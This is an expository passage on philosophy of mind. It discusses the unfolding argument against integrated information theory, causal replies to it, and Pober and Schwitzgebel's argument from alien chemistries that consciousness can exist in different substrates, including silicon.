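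*On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (Brownstein, 2025) proposes a way for experience to affect the brain. Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of different outcomes, and Brownstein suggests that qualia help determine which outcome occurs. When someone sees the blue of the ocean, the experience would make one course of events in the brain more likely, leading the person to write about the blue. The proposal requires changing the Born rule, the standard formula for those probabilities, which has passed every experimental test so far.

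If Brownstein is right, the difference isn't entirely hidden. A neuron influenced by qualia would respond with slightly different probabilities from a chip that obeyed the standard formula, and a tester could tell them apart with enough trials. The theory then explains how experience influences reports, but it is no longer an example of matched systems with different experiences. The same applies to any theory that answers Shiller by giving the special factor its own effect on behaviour, because a matched unit would have to reproduce that effect.

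### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues developed the problem into an objection to IIT called the "unfolding argument". It relies on the fact that a system without feedback can reproduce the responses of any system with feedback. Hanson and Walker explain the argument in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020).

For example, suppose a device receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A single gate can do this by feeding its last answer back to itself:

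s(t) = s(t−1) ⊕ x(t),

where x is the input, s is the answer, and ⊕ gives 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the answers 1, 1, 0, 1. To unfold the device, an engineer builds a row of gates, one for each step. The first gate deals with the first input and passes its answer to the second gate, which deals with the second input, and so on. The answers are the same, but no gate ever affects itself or an earlier gate, so the row has a φ of zero.

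A row of a thousand gates runs for a thousand steps. Unfolding an hour of a brain's activity in one-millisecond steps would take 3.6 million copies of its 86 billion neurons, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ units. Nobody will build such a system, but it would give all the reports the brain would have given in that hour.

Researchers test theories of consciousness largely by comparing the theories' predictions with what people report. If they trust the unfolded brain's reports, IIT is false, because a system with a φ of zero is conscious. If they distrust those reports because IIT implies the system has no experience, they are using the theory to decide which evidence counts against it. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this type are either false or beyond scientific testing.

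The argument also applies to biological theories, with a silicon brain in place of the unfolded one. It poses a problem for Chalmers too, because the unfolded brain doesn't have the original's functional organization at the level of neurons. Each of its units works only once and never influences itself. If Chalmers denies that it has the original's experience, he also accepts a difference that reports can't reveal. Erik Hoel's dilemma about lookup tables, in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies both to theories based on function and to those based on causal structure. Only someone who thinks the right behaviour is enough for experience, whatever produces it, avoids the problem completely, and that person has to accept that a giant lookup table with the right behaviour would have experience.

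### Evidence from ordinary brains

Defenders of IIT can reply that researchers should first test the theory on healthy adults and then apply it to strange systems, as Marshall and colleagues recommend. Science usually works this way. Geologists learned about the Earth's core from waves they could measure, without visiting it. Even if nobody ever unfolded a brain, it would count strongly against the theory if parts of the brain with high integrated information turned out to have nothing to do with people's experience.

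Some of the evidence fits IIT. The cerebellum has a huge number of neurons, but losing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT's defenders say this is because its modules have few connections with one another. Cutting the main connection between the brain's hemispheres seems to divide consciousness, as we would expect from the theory.

Cerullo shows how little this settles by inventing a rival theory as a joke. In "Circular Coordinated Message Theory", consciousness is information travelling in loops, measured by a quantity called Omicron. The theory gives the same results for the cerebellum and for divided brains. A biological theorist or a functionalist could also explain these cases, since ordinary brains have living tissue, feedback and the right organization together. Tests on ordinary brains can rule out theories about which brain processes matter, but they can't show which of several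 features of the same process consciousness depends on.

IIT's defenders hope to narrow the choice by starting from experience. If a unified experience requires an irreducible physical basis, a feed-forward system can't have a unified experience, whatever it reports. Cerullo objects that the axioms include more than experience reveals. For example, Tononi holds that seeing a dark room is a rich experience partly because it excludes every other scene the person could have seen. Cerullo doesn't share this intuition. People can also agree that their experience is unified but disagree about what that unity physically requires, so even perfect knowledge of one's own experience might leave its physical basis open.

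### Different causes for the same words

A better reply, which Bernice could give in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, is that the same words can have different causes. If pain is a process in living neurons, that process causes a person with neurons to say "my head hurts", even though a different process would cause someone with chips to say the same words.

*Only what exists can cause* gives the reply in terms of IIT. Suppose someone decides to ask a question and raises a hand. Tononi and colleagues trace the movement back to a large complex in the cortex, whose structure is the experience of deciding. If the same hand rises because of a burst of activity in the spinal cord during deep sleep, they find only tiny, scattered causes. They would presumably say the same of Twin Tononi's speeches. In their view, only what exists for itself can truly cause anything,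 and the twin isn't a single thing that exists for itself.

They also distinguish causing from predicting. Suppose two identical rows of dominoes start to fall at the same moment. The fall of the fifth domino in one row predicts the fall of the sixth in both rows, but causes it only in its own. Similarly, predicting every word a person says from the state of their neurons would not show that the neurons, rather than the experience, caused the words.

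This reply removes the most alarming part of the problem, because people's experiences can cause their reports even if a substitute without experience would have given the same reports. It doesn't fully answer Shanahan. He could accept that the complex in Tononi's cortex causes Tononi's words and still point out that its high Φ makes no difference to which words they are, since a process with low Φ would have produced the same ones.

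Biological theorists still face a problem of evidence. They may know that some process in their brains causes their reports of pain, and even that this process is pain, but they can't tell from those reports whether it is pain because living cells carry it out or because of how its parts affect one another. Functionalists can't tell either, since reports from ordinary brains fit both views, and so would reports from brains full of matched chips. Both sides therefore need other reasons, such as which view is simpler or better explains why one process feels different from another.

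Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, raise a related worry about evolution. If a system with no integrated information could do everything we do, it is unclear what advantage our ancestors gained from experience. Part of the answer may be that integrated brains are smaller and use less energy, so natural selection could favour them. Findlay's computer needed 117 units to do what four gates did, and an unfolded brain would be enormous. On that account, selection did not have to favour experience itself, because experience comes with an efficient design.

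### The case from other chemistries

Pober and Schwitzgebel defend the view that consciousness can exist in very different materials, but they don't rely on neuron replacement. They agree with Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Block that probably only a neuron could do everything a neuron does, and accept that humanlike experience may therefore require something close to a human brain. They ask whether *any* kind of experience could exist in a different material. They call this substrate flexibility, which comes in degrees. For example, a cup can be made of glass or ceramic but not of air.

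Their argument has three premises. First, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist at some time in the observable universe. These species pursue complex goals and communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whether or not they are conscious. Second, these species have substantially different substrates. Third, some species with substantially different substrates are conscious. It follows that consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

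A thousand species would be only one for every billion galaxies. In a survey of scientists that Pober and Schwitzgebel cite, the median estimate was more than one technological civilization *per galaxy*. Nobody has observed any of these civilizations, as a reader of *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel's post introducing the argument, pointed out, so the premise rests on estimates of how often life and technology arise. But even if those estimates are far too high, the total could still be at least a thousand.

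The second premise draws on chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, but researchers count about 10⁵⁴ possible sets that use the same elements, and a partial search found thousands that seem to work about as well. Life elsewhere might also use other elements. Researchers have got a bacterial protein to form bonds between silicon and carbon. Silicon also forms a much wider range of stable compounds in sulphuric acid, which occurs in the clouds of Venus, than in water. Long chains of silicon are unlikely to form the backbone of life, but silicon could still play a large part in molecules with a carbon backbone.

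The third premise rests on Schwitzgebel's Copernican reasoning, which Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) turn into a default assumption called the Copernican principle of consciousness. Under this principle, without evidence to the contrary, we shouldn't think we are special among behaviourally sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20 per cent were, there would be at least 200 conscious species, and it would be odd if they all happened to share our chemistry.

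Another reader complained that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. That is a fairer criticism of the third premise than of the first two, which are about behaviour and chemistry and don't assume the conclusion. Pober and Schwitzgebel expect any division between conscious and unconscious species to correspond to some important difference in function. Someone who thinks our particular chemistry produces experience won't expect that, but they then have to explain why our chemistry is special among all those that support language and cooperation, and the fact that we have it is a weak reason.

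The conclusion is a problem for anyone who thinks experience requires human-style neural tissue. It is compatible with most of what Godfrey-Smith, Seth, and Bekkers and Ciaunica believe, because aliens with unfamiliar chemistry would presumably still metabolize and maintain themselves. It also doesn't directly support organizational invariance, because the aliens' brains would probably work too differently from ours for the aliens to be functional isomorphs of anyone on Earth.

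Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that the argument from alien life gives no such reason for the chips in current AI systems. Pober claims only that nobody has yet made the case for chips, not that metabolism or any other biological process is necessary for consciousness.

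Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that beings made of other materials can be conscious, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon systems, provided they can become sophisticated enough. Anyone who excludes them should show either that chips can't support the kind of behaviour that would lead us to consider an alien conscious, or that silicon has some other disadvantage compared with carbon. In his view, the failure of the neuron replacement argument is at best very weak evidence for either.
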